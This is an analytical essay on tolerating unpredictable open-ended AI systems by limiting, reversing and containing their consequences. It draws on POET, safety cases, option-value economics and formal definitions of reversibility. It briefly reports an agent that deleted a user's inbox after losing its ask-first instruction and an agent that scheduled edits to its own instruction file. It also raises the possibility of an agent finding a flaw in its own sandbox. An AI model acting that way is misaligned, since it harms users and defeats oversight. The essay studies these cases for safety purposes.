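# Reversibility and Containment of Consequences as the Test for Tolerating Unpredictable AI Behavior

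## Unpredictable AI systems and the proposal to limit their consequences

Engineers usually establish that a machine is safe by predicting what it will do. They specify its behavior, analyze how it could fail, and put it into service once tests show that it meets the specification. This method suits some AI systems poorly, because people run them to get results that nobody foresaw, such as a faster algorithm, a new rule for packing bins, or an unfamiliar way of walking. One response is to require less prediction and more control over the consequences of unexpected behavior. On this view, an unpredictable system is tolerable to the extent that people can undo its effects, contain them, and notice them in time.

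### Open-ended search

Most machine learning is directed. A programmer writes down an objective, such as accuracy in labeling images, and an algorithm adjusts a model until the model scores well on it. In open-ended search, the programmer instead sets up conditions under which many different things can arise, without specifying which one should. The idea comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers imitate biological evolution in software. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of Tierra, an early program in which self-copying pieces of code evolved in a shared memory. Tierra started with one human-written replicator and produced parasites, then parasites of those parasites.

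Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a system small enough to follow in detail. POET invents obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It starts with one flat course and an untrained neural network that controls the walker's legs, then repeats three operations. First, it randomly alters existing courses, for example by raising a stump or widening a gap, and keeps a new course only if the walker paired with it scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. (A walker solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.) Second, it trains each walker on its own course. Third, it periodically tests walkers on one another's courses, replacing a course's current walker whenever another does better.

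On the flat course, the first walker learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET added small stumps to a copy of the course. The walker's descendant stumbled over them for several hundred iterations before it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, an exchange brought this walker back to the flat course, where it displaced the shuffler. No one had planned for the obstacle course to produce a better gait for flat ground. After 3,000 iterations each, the shuffling gait scored 309 and the upright gait scored 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the shuffler for 3,000 iterations with exchanges switched off, and its gait hardly changed.

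Much of POET's success came from surprises of this kind. With exchanges switched off for whole runs, it solved none of the courses in its hardest category. Walkers trained from scratch on courses that POET had invented and solved also did badly. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers learned to freeze in front of obstacles because the penalty for falling was 100 points. The comparison slightly favors POET, because it used courses POET had already solved. Still, it suggests that a designer who removed the unpredictability would also lose much of the benefit.

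### Novelty and learnability

"Surprising" is too loose a word to carry a safety argument. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a stricter one. A system is open-ended, for a given observer, if and only if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. They call these things artifacts, and an artifact may be a program, a design, a theorem or a trained walker. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition and restate it; with their symbols slightly shortened, it runs as follows. Let $A_t$ be the artifact that appears at time $t$, and let $M_t$ be the observer's predictive model after seeing every artifact up to $t$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly that model predicts a later artifact $A_u$, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the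 average over chance. Write $e(t,u)$ for the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_u)]$. Novelty is then the condition

$$\text{for all } u>t \text{ there is some } v>u \text{ with } \; e(t,v) > e(t,u).$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact: some still later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

$$e(s,u) < e(t,u) \;\text{ whenever }\; t<s<u.$$

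Under the second condition, the artifact stays fixed, and an observer who has seen a longer history predicts it better. The two conditions are compatible because only the second lets the observer's knowledge grow.

A television showing random static fails the test of novelty because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the observer sees new things but cannot learn to predict them, since past channels give no information about the next. Open-endedness depends as much on the observer as on the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering can, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject finds nothing new in them. Open-endedness also depends on the time span. They judge that AdA, an agent trained on billions of variants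 of simulated tasks, stays open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty levels off, and that POET would level off once its walkers could cross every terrain the simulator can generate.

So no existing system clearly satisfies the definition without a time limit. Sheth and colleagues accept this and place current systems on a continuum, with static models at one end. They worry most about agents that are built on large language models and can keep memories, acquire skills or rewrite their own instructions.

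### Assurance when novelty is the purpose

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold (quoted in NCC Group's 2026 slides on safety cases). For safety, the claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out these grounds in a document called a safety case, and AI developers have begun to adopt the format. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ties each safety case to a particular training or deployment context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim ("the model cannot do X"), evidence such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

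Lee and colleagues write that classical safety cases "depend on predictability". The same input yields the same output, analysts can list the hazards in advance, and once the system has passed, the case remains valid until the design changes. Ordinary AI models already fit these conditions poorly. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, they often have no settled right answer to test against, and a supplier may update the model without warning. For a model that sorts invoices, these are gaps in knowledge that more testing can reduce. But if a safety case could fully anticipate the artifacts of an open-ended system, that system would no longer be useful. Whoever signs the case at time $t$ is an observer with the model $M_t$, and under the novelty condition, this person's predictions will eventually get worse while the case remains in force.

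Sheth and colleagues turn this into a statement about risk. Let $h(A)\ge 0$ be the harm an artifact does. The estimated risk at time $t$ from a later artifact $A_{t'}$ is $R_t(A_{t'}) := \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$, the harm the observer expects given present knowledge, and an artifact counts as acceptably safe if this stays at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if

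$$\exists\, t<t'<t^* : \;\; R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \;\;\text{and}\;\; R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

In other words, a result that looks safe now may precede one above the threshold. This defines a kind of failure but does not prove that open-ended systems must suffer it. Novelty alone would not prove it either, because an artifact can be hard to predict and harmless. The formula also describes a less serious problem than the one that motivates it. Both risks carry the subscript $t$, so both are estimated at the same moment, and an assessor who looked far enough ahead would see the danger coming. It would be worse if the estimate for the later artifact also fell below the threshold and was wrong because it relied on outdated knowledge.

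Safety engineers have a way to handle safety cases that go out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. It recommends stating the conditions under which a case lapses and the events that reopen it, such as model updates and jumps in capability. This suits a product that changes in numbered versions. In POET, however, visiting walkers displaced residents more than 9,000 times in each ten-day run. A rule that reopened the case at every such change would reopen it over 900 times a day, and a looser rule would need a way to tell in advance which changes matter.

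POET also shows that an assessor can sometimes bound $h$ while knowing very little about $A$. Although nobody could have forecast its gaits, anyone could have predicted that they would be harmless, because a simulated walker that falls over only loses points in a simulation.

### From creativity and control to irreversible failure

Ecoffet and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to examine how open-ended search relates to the established problems of AI safety. They asked whether designers can constrain such a search enough to make its products safe without stifling it. They had doubts because a designer influences the outcome only indirectly. The designer translates an aim into incentives for the whole process, which then produces agents with their own incentives. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. They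 compared the designer to someone who regulates an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest left the pest alone and devastated the local ecology. Ecoffet and colleagues offered few confident recommendations, and suggested studying controllability in low-stakes systems before the problem becomes critical. They hoped that open-ended processes might show high-level regularities even where the details are unpredictable.

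Some later work supports that hope. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, with each new program evolved to beat all its predecessors. Over many rounds the programs became better all-round fighters, and separate runs grew more alike in behavior. However, the experiment covered only one game with fixed rules. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) gives a theoretical argument against that hope, that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once. If that is right, isolation may protect the outside world while the agents inside become less safe, which matters if anyone wants to release them.

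By 2024 the concern had shifted toward what AI systems do. Hughes and colleagues called open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design" and considered them more dangerous when they act directly on their surroundings. The possible remedies they listed include impact regularization, which penalizes an agent for side effects on its environment and so addresses consequences more than behavior.

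Sheth and colleagues go further in the same direction. They describe an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, that had access to a user's email and an instruction to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. The cause was a memory fault rather than creative behavior, so the incident is weak evidence about open-ended search. It is better evidence about what makes a surprise serious, since the damage to the user depended on whether copies of the mail survived. Sheth and colleagues would allow freer exploration in art and games. They see the central danger as unconstrained deployment "in settings where failures could be severe or irreversible", and they suggest limiting real-world interventions, or keeping systems in sandboxes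 (closed computing environments), while oversight methods mature.

### The proposal

Under the proposal, assessors would judge an open-ended AI system by what its unexpected behavior could do rather than by how well anyone can predict it. They would tolerate unpredictable behavior in proportion to how well people can limit and repair the results. Reversibility means that someone can restore what an action changed. Containment means that the effects can spread only so far, whatever the system does. Observability means that people can find out what the system did and what resulted. The reasoning is that people may be able to estimate how much harm a surprise could do even when they cannot predict which surprise will occur.

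Several works from 2026 come close to this proposal. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, treats incomplete understanding of software as permanent and asks whether each action stayed within proper authority, left evidence that people can inspect, and can be reversed or challenged when needed. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for judging the maturity of an AI agent, includes practical versions of all three properties: constraints that keep a mistake from doing serious harm, a way to undo or compensate for real-world actions, and records that let people trace each run. Neither work treats these properties as enough to permit unpredictability. Dykstra also calls for explicit assumptions and a responsible person, and the checklist has many other items.

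A system can also have each property nominally but lack it for the effects that matter. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a case in which a team can roll back an agent's code changes, but a message the agent sent remains public. Bühler and Biagiola (2026), in *AgentSpy*, point out that an agent's own log does not show what the programs it launched did. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a doubt more central to the proposal, that rollbacks and emergency shutdowns may not work for agents that operate on their own in novel situations or take irreversible actions. Open-ended systems are meant to enter novel situations. When such a system does something new, someone has to judge whether the effects are reversible, and that judgment is itself a prediction, though a narrower one than a forecast of everything the system will do.

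## Why limited consequences might stand in for predictability

The case for judging an open-ended system by its possible consequences has four premises:

1. Nobody can forecast exactly what an open-ended system will do.
2. People can nevertheless set a limit on what it is able to do.
3. For everything within that limit, they can make the residual harm small. (Residual harm is what remains after detection, repair and compensation.)
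4. If the worst residual harm is small, people may tolerate the system, however unpredictable it is.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of open-endedness. The next two concern what engineers and institutions can achieve, and the last is a moral claim about what makes a risk acceptable.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

Let $x$ be something the system might do and $h(x)$ the harm it would cause. An assessor who works by prediction has a probability distribution $P_t$ over the system's behavior, based on what the assessor knows at time $t$, and requires that

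$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}[h(x)] \le \epsilon .$$

This is the test of acceptable risk that Sheth and colleagues use, applied to actions instead of artifacts. The alternative does without $P_t$. Let $X$ be the set of everything the system is able to do, and $r(x)$ the residual harm of $x$. The assessor now requires that

$$\max_{x\in X} r(x) \le \epsilon .$$

An average can never exceed the largest value that goes into it. So if the second condition holds, expected residual harm stays at or below $\epsilon$ under every distribution over $X$, including those the assessor never thought of. The first condition gives no such protection. Suppose the threshold is 1 and one possible action would do 1,000 units of harm. If the assessor gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, it adds only 0.1 to expected harm, and the system may pass. If the true probability is 1 in 100, that action alone contributes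 10. Under the second condition its probability is irrelevant: someone must either take the action out of $X$ or bring its residual harm down to 1. (Here $x$ has to stand for a whole run of the system, since many small harms can add up to a large one.)

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses. They define an agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius, or how far the damage reaches. Better prediction helps with the probability, repair lowers the severity, and containment shrinks the blast radius. If people can cap severity and blast radius, expected harm has a known upper limit even when a harmful action is certain.

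There is also a moral reason to look beyond averages. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1-in-10 chance that ten people die. Both have an expected toll of one death, but he thinks there are moral reasons to regard one as worse than the other. Advocates of precaution give priority to preventing the large, improbable accident, and limiting the maximum harm applies the same priority.

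### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a more precise account of why reversible choices are worth more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it for decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In their example, as Sunstein (2008) retells it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, an authority must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cutting, and it does not yet know what each choice is worth. If it preserves the forest and later learns that logging would have been better, it can still log, but it cannot undo a mistaken decision to log. The authority should therefore treat losing the option to preserve the forest as a disadvantage of logging.

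Economists call this cost quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the same year, Claude Henry reached a closely related result, the "irreversibility effect", which is that a rational person who expects to know more before making later choices will take a less irreversible position today. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory test in which people made a portfolio decision and then an investment decision. Their choices strongly supported the effect. Fisher later listed three conditions for the extra value to arise: future costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty may shrink over time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible.

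A small example compares undoing an action with waiting. Suppose an action gains 100 with probability 0.7 and loses 150 otherwise. Acting now has an expected value of $0.7\times100-0.3\times150=25$. If waiting to learn which case holds loses 10, then waiting and acting only in the good case has an expected value of $0.7\times100-10=60$. Now suppose people can undo the bad case, so that it loses only 20, including both the repair and the damage done in the meantime. Acting now then has an expected value of $0.7\times100-0.3\times20=64$, slightly more than waiting.

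| Choice | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act now, with no way back | 25 | −150 |
| Wait, then act only in the good case | 60 | −10 |
| Act now and undo the bad case | 64 | −20 |

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, measure quasi-option value by comparing two people who wait, one who will use the new information and one who will ignore it. Here, waiting is worth 60 to the first person. The second loses 10 by waiting and then acts regardless, for a net value of 15. The difference of 45 equals the expected loss that the information prevents, $0.3\times150$. Fisher and Hanemann treat this difference as a tax on the irreversible action, which corrects the decision of anyone who left learning out of the calculation.

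The example also shows how far reversibility can replace prediction. Let $p$ be the probability of the good case. Without a way back, acting now beats waiting only if $p$ exceeds about 0.93. If people can undo the bad case, 0.5 is enough. An assessor then needs to think a good result more likely than not, rather than almost certain, but still has to judge its probability. This lower threshold also depends on the repair. At $p=0.7$, acting now stops being the better choice if the loss from undoing the bad case exceeds about 33, or if the repair works less than about nine times in ten, assuming that a failed repair brings the full loss of 150. Late detection, or a mistaken belief that an action is reversible, could easily eliminate the advantage of acting now.

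For cases where the probabilities are unknown, *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* replaces expected value with a rule that selects the choice with the best worst outcome. The results resemble those of the earlier literature, with important quantitative differences. This rule is too strict here because it selects doing nothing in the table, and would select it over any action that could turn out even slightly badly. The proposal for open-ended systems avoids this by setting a ceiling on the worst case instead of ranking choices by it. With a ceiling of 20, both waiting and acting with a way back qualify, and people can then choose between them by expected value.

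### Learning from a system that keeps changing

Waiting resolves doubts about any given artifact from an open-ended system, but later artifacts will be harder to predict, so the observer has to wait again. If such a system produced 100 new kinds of action, each with the odds in the example, the total loss from waiting would be 1,000, while the loss from acting and then undoing the bad cases would average 600. People cannot wait until an open-ended system becomes predictable, and this is a better argument for reversibility than any single comparison of losses.

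People often have to run an AI system to learn what it does. Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn about the forest whether or not anyone cut down a tree. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only the action itself yields the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field holds oil in commercial quantities. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critics that dependent learning strengthens the case for acting now. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* studies the hardest case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

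Containment can help even when an action can't be undone. Suppose that in the example someone can first try the action at a tenth of its full scale. The loss in the bad case is then 15 instead of 150, and if the trial reveals which case holds, the plan is worth $0.7\times100-0.3\times15=65.5$. This is slightly better than acting at full scale with the option to undo the result. But the figure assumes that a small trial reveals as much as a large one. Fisher and Hanemann criticize a similar assumption in an earlier model, where any amount of development supplied all the information. They point out that the right amount of development depends on how quickly the information accumulates. A small trial of an AI system may miss effects that appear only when many people use it.

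### When waiting also forecloses options

Sunstein accepts the logic of option value but denies that it always favors caution. Restricting fossil fuels preserves the option of a cooler climate, but it may also push countries toward nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks, and it commits money to equipment whose cost nobody can recover. He concludes that decision-makers usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Some economists have used the theory to argue for smaller investments in cutting emissions. Sunstein thinks the permanent losses from climate change justify the permanent costs of greater cuts, but he bases this on a comparison of the losses, not on option theory alone.

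The same reply applies to AI. If a system that designs medicines is delayed, patients who could have used those medicines may die. The example obscures this harm by setting the loss from waiting at 10. If the loss is more than 45, acting at once is better even when the action is irreversible. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets rules for automating software work, includes the time available as a separate criterion. People cannot approve actions one by one when events leave less time than a competent person needs to review each one.

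Sunstein's reply is a stronger objection to waiting than to acting reversibly, because someone who acts but can back out gets the benefit without delay. But making an action reversible can itself take time, and limits on a system can prevent the discoveries that made it attractive. Whoever imposes such limits should count those losses too.

He also warns that the word "irreversible" can cover too much. In a narrow sense every act is irreversible, because a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July elsewhere. The word is useful only for losses that matter, and reversing an act must likewise mean restoring what matters in the earlier state.

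### Which unknown effects deserve weight

The worked example has two outcomes, both known in advance, but an open-ended system may have effects that nobody listed. Hansson illustrates the difference with a gambler at a roulette table and an explorer entering an unknown jungle. The gambler can calculate every probability, while the explorer knows there are tigers and snakes but not how likely they are to attack, and the jungle may also hold dangerous species that no one has heard of. Hansson calls the habit of treating the jungle like a casino "the tuxedo syndrome".

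Yet people cannot act on every danger they can imagine. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water that might spread until it had replaced all the natural water on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, but if researchers had obeyed the warning, they would not have repeated the experiments and might still not know that. Hansson therefore proposes four informal criteria for deciding when to give weight to unknown dangers.

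- **Asymmetry.** One choice must involve more uncertainty than the other. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark could conceivably lead to nuclear war, but so could a decision not to build it. Releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one is much more uncertain than leaving the soil alone. Hansson considers asymmetry necessary but not sufficient.
- **Novelty.** Unknown dangers come mainly from untested phenomena. Spraying a new substance into the stratosphere is new in a way that another bridge is not.
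- **Limits in space and time.** If people know that the effects cannot spread far or last long, the unknown ones are less urgent.
- **Interference with complex systems in balance.** After a major disturbance, it may be impossible to restore an ecosystem or the atmosphere.

An open-ended system always does badly on novelty, because novelty is its purpose. Whether its unknown effects deserve much weight therefore depends mostly on the last two criteria. POET does well on both, because its surprises stay inside a simulation. An equally inventive system that released organisms into a river would do badly. Hansson's list comes close to the proposal, since containment limits effects in space and time, and irreversibility is his stated reason for worrying about complex systems. But he offers the criteria as aids to intuitive judgment, and he writes that known limits "reduce the urgency" of unknown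 effects, which is weaker than saying they make a system acceptable.

Taken literally, the maximum of $r(x)$ in the worst-case condition is never small, because someone can always invent a chain of events that leads from a harmless act to a catastrophe. An email from an AI agent might start a quarrel that ends in a war. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) describes two ways to defeat arguments from mere possibility. The first is to show that something equally bad is just as plausible without the action, and the second is to show that the action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. The first defeats the email argument, since people's own emails start quarrels too. The possibility that an agent with access to a DNA supplier orders a dangerous sequence is harder to dismiss, because it depends on an ability that someone chose to grant.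 After this filtering, the maximum covers the worst credible outcome, and assessors have to judge what is credible.

### Testing the premises

Designers already limit what agents can do without having to predict their behavior. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers of limits around an agent: a sandbox for its processes, isolation of its files, restrictions on its network access, limits on how often it may call other services, and a cap on its budget. Codex CLI, a coding agent, has a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox is meant to guarantee that any damage is limited. Tighter limits also reduce what an agent can accomplish.

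Nagaraj and Lee give another reason to limit an AI's abilities. In their model of an arms race between AI-assisted attackers and defenders, removing a catastrophic ability altogether protects against attackers however skilled they become, whereas detection has to improve whenever the attackers do. Similarly, a company that never connects an agent to its payment system does not need to estimate how skillfully the agent could use it to commit fraud.

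However, a limit applies to a system only while its abilities stay the same, and some agents acquire new ones. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that the public registry of add-on skills for OpenClaw agents grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch, and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior, and people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. A list of that agent's abilities made on the first day would have been outdated. The limit has to cover abilities that the agent can obtain, or someone has to stop it from obtaining them.

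A system can also do harm through its results. Sheth and colleagues mention a series of scientific discoveries that might include one enabling dangerous biological agents. The system might only print text, leaving the remaining steps to whoever reads it, so limits on the system's own actions are a poor guide to the harm. Keeping the text secret would contain the harm, but it would also mean giving up the discovery.

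The premise that people can make the worst residual harm small faces a formal objection. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible, neither detection nor repair can keep the worst outcomes within a limit, and nothing substitutes for prevention. They assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which already contains much of the conclusion. The assumption would fail wherever a working check held each action until someone approved it. Still, the result shows that the premise requires keeping actions that are both severe and irreversible outside the set $X$, because no later effort will reduce their residual harm. Nagaraj and Lee also emphasize that agents built on the same model can fail together, so the total harm may be large even if the maximum for one agent is small.

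Writing $r(x)\le\epsilon$ also assumes that one number can express every harm. This conflicts with a second conception of irreversibility that Sunstein describes, in which people who mourn an extinct species usually mean that they have lost something unique that no sum of money matches in kind. An assessor can partly accommodate this view by setting separate limits for different kinds of loss, such as money, health and privacy. The limit may have to be zero for some losses.

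A small worst case may not be enough to justify tolerance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action "because reversibility converts an error into a cost", but it lists four others: the severity of an error, the time available, whether anything independent of the model can check the result, and whether an adversary can influence the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by how people can recover from them, likewise declines to use reversibility as a replacement for severity, authorization or field-specific limits.

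It also matters who bears the harm. Hansson observes that people judge a danger differently when someone exposes others to it for profit, even if the expected harm is the same. If an agent alters a stranger's records and restores them an hour later, it may cause almost no lasting damage, but the stranger can still object that nobody asked them first. Limiting the worst case addresses the concern that surprises might be disastrous, but does not give anyone permission to experiment on other people.

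A system can also be acceptable without a small worst case. People accept cars and surgery, which can kill people, because they know roughly how often that happens. The worst-case condition is therefore most useful where such knowledge is missing, as it is for open-ended systems, but applying it will rule out some systems that better knowledge would have justified.

### The return of prediction

The idea of replacing forecasts with easy correction is older than the debate about AI. David Collingridge, whose argument Croy (1996) examines in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, described a "dilemma of control" in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Engineers could easily have altered the car in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect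 on air quality. Collingridge advised people to stop trying to forecast and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He held that people can judge this flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings.

Croy objects that staying flexible still requires prediction. Anyone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring or correcting it. Flexibility is also expensive, and mistakes may be rare or trivial, so deciding how much flexibility to pay for requires predicting how bad the mistakes will be. Croy argues that under complete ignorance, there is no reason to prefer the flexible path to a random one.

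The numerical example supports him on how much reversibility is worth. For someone who must act now or not at all, being able to undo the bad case is worth up to 39, the difference between 64 and 25. For someone who can also wait, it is worth at most 4. If the probability of the bad case is 1 percent instead of 30 percent, the 39 falls to 1.3. Deciding how much to put into reversibility therefore requires some estimate of these quantities.

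Setting an upper bound on consequences requires less knowledge than forecasting them, because a forecast can be wrong by being too high or too low, while an upper bound is dangerous only if it is too low. This is a reply to Croy on whether a system is safe enough, which is a separate question from whether its safeguards are worth their price. Hansson gives the example of physicists who worried that more powerful particle accelerators might create a new form of matter that would swallow the Earth. They dismissed the fear without predicting everything the machines would produce, because particles from space already strike the Earth with the same or higher energies. His sprinkler example is similar. A factory may install sprinklers even where calculations suggest a fire is very improbable, because they also work on fires whose causes nobody included in the calculations.

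The reply is weaker when the harm depends on the surroundings. To include them, let $w$ be a state of the world and $W$ the set of states that might obtain. The condition becomes

$$\max_{x\in X,\; w\in W} r(x,w)\le\epsilon .$$

Leaving a dangerous state out of $W$ is as bad as leaving a dangerous action out of $X$. A person can sometimes check the relevant facts beforehand, for instance by confirming that a mailbox has working backups. But nobody can check in this way how a market or an ecosystem will respond to something it has never encountered, so Collingridge's hope of judging flexibility from the system alone fails in such cases.

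It also fails when the boundary holds only because the system has not found a way past it. An agent that writes programs and searches for new techniques might discover a flaw in its own sandbox. The contents of $X$ would then depend on what the agent discovers, which nobody can forecast. Adding layers helps less than it seems to. Hansson points out that two safety valves may fail together because of the same faulty maintenance or the same extreme temperature, so engineers cannot simply multiply their separate chances of failure. Two layers of software that share a flaw can fail together in the same way.

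In other cases a bound is easy to find but too high to be useful. A $500 prepaid card limits what an agent can spend, but not the damage that a $500 purchase can do. For an agent with money, open internet access and the ability to persuade people, the only defensible upper bound may be a catastrophe. An assessor who still wants to approve the agent will have to argue that the catastrophe is unlikely, which means forecasting the agent's behavior after all.

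## What it means to undo an action

Any limit on the harm an open-ended system can do depends partly on what people can fix afterward. But "undo" has several meanings, and an action can be reversible under one and irreversible under another.

### Inverse actions

The strictest definition borrows the idea of an inverse from mathematics. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use it to work out how well an AI agent can adapt when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Let $\mathrm{exec}(a)$ be the function that takes the state of the world before action $a$ to the state after it. The action is reversible if some action $a^{-1}$ satisfies

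$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1})\circ\mathrm{exec}(a)\equiv\mathrm{id},$$

where $\mathrm{id}$ is the function that changes nothing. One of their examples is creating a file and then deleting it. Another is setting a flag, a yes-or-no marker in a program, and then unsetting it.

Unsetting the flag restores the earlier state only if the flag was unset before the agent acted. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that find sequences of actions leading to a goal, handle this by stating which situations a claim of reversibility covers. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) calls an action $a$ uniformly reversible relative to a set of states $S$ if the same sequence of actions, performed after $a$, restores the starting state for every state in $S$ where $a$ is possible. Setting the flag is uniformly reversible if $S$ contains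 only states in which the flag is unset.

Zhai and colleagues also classify harmless actions, such as reading a file, as idempotent. Their formula for this class, $\mathrm{exec}(a)\circ\mathrm{exec}(a)\equiv\mathrm{exec}(a)$, is too weak because it requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that condition, so software that relied on the formula would treat deleting someone's only copy of a file as harmless.

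Even with these repairs, no physical act satisfies the strict definition. Creating and deleting a file takes time and electricity and warms the processor slightly. Zhai and colleagues leave time and computation out of the state because nobody can recover them. Uffink's *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics* discusses Max Planck's view that a process is irreversible if there is no way to restore the whole of nature to its earlier condition. By that standard, everything an agent does is irreversible.

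Uffink also distinguishes three senses of "possible". A process may be possible because a theory allows it, because the actual world contains the means for it, or because it is available to us. Physicists generally see the third sense as a drawback, since it makes a law of nature depend on human skill. But the third sense matters most when deciding whether to let an agent act, because knowing that physics permits a shredded letter to be reassembled is little help to an owner who can't do it.

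### What matters, to whom, and at what cost

Here, an action is reversible if a named party can restore everything that matters in the earlier state, within a stated time and at a stated cost. To be usable, the definition must also specify what need not be restored. Changing any of these conditions can change whether an action counts as reversible. For example, an administrator may be able to recover a deleted mailbox when its owner cannot, but only during the 30 days that the company keeps backups.

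*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines two kinds of reversibility within a cost budget $k$. An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its outcome, there is some way back to the state before it that costs at most $k$, though taking it may require luck. It is strongly reversible if a plan guarantees a return to that state for at most $k$.

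Their example is an agent that shops online. Every step costs 1, except that returning an item after it has shipped costs 10. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, the item may turn out to have sold out. The agent can undo this step for 1 either way, by removing the item if it was added or searching again if it had sold out. Placing an order is harder to undo. If the item has not shipped, the agent must cancel the order, search again and put the item back in the cart, which costs at least 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return it first, and the total is at least 12. The item can sell out any number of times before the agent gets it back into the cart, so no finite budget guarantees that the agent can undo the order.

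That last result depends on requiring the item to be back in the cart, which few shoppers would care about. Someone who regrets an order wants the money back and no parcel. If nothing else matters, sending the item back is enough, and the cost is at most 10. The guaranteed cost of undoing the order fell from unlimited to 10 only because we decided that the cart doesn't matter.

### Counting the states an action puts out of reach

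The definitions so far concern returning to one particular state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) instead measure how many states an action puts out of reach. They wanted to train agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking vases while carrying a box across a room, without anyone having to list the vases beforehand.

Let $R(x;y)$ express how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version it is the probability of ever getting there. Let $s$ be the current state, $s'$ a baseline state to compare it with, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of possible states. Relative reachability is

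$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\big),$$

the average loss of access over all states. During training, the agent's reward falls in proportion to $d$. It can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each whole or broken, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. The room has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is whole. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four states, so $d=4/8=0.5$. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one state, so $d=7/8=0.875$. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

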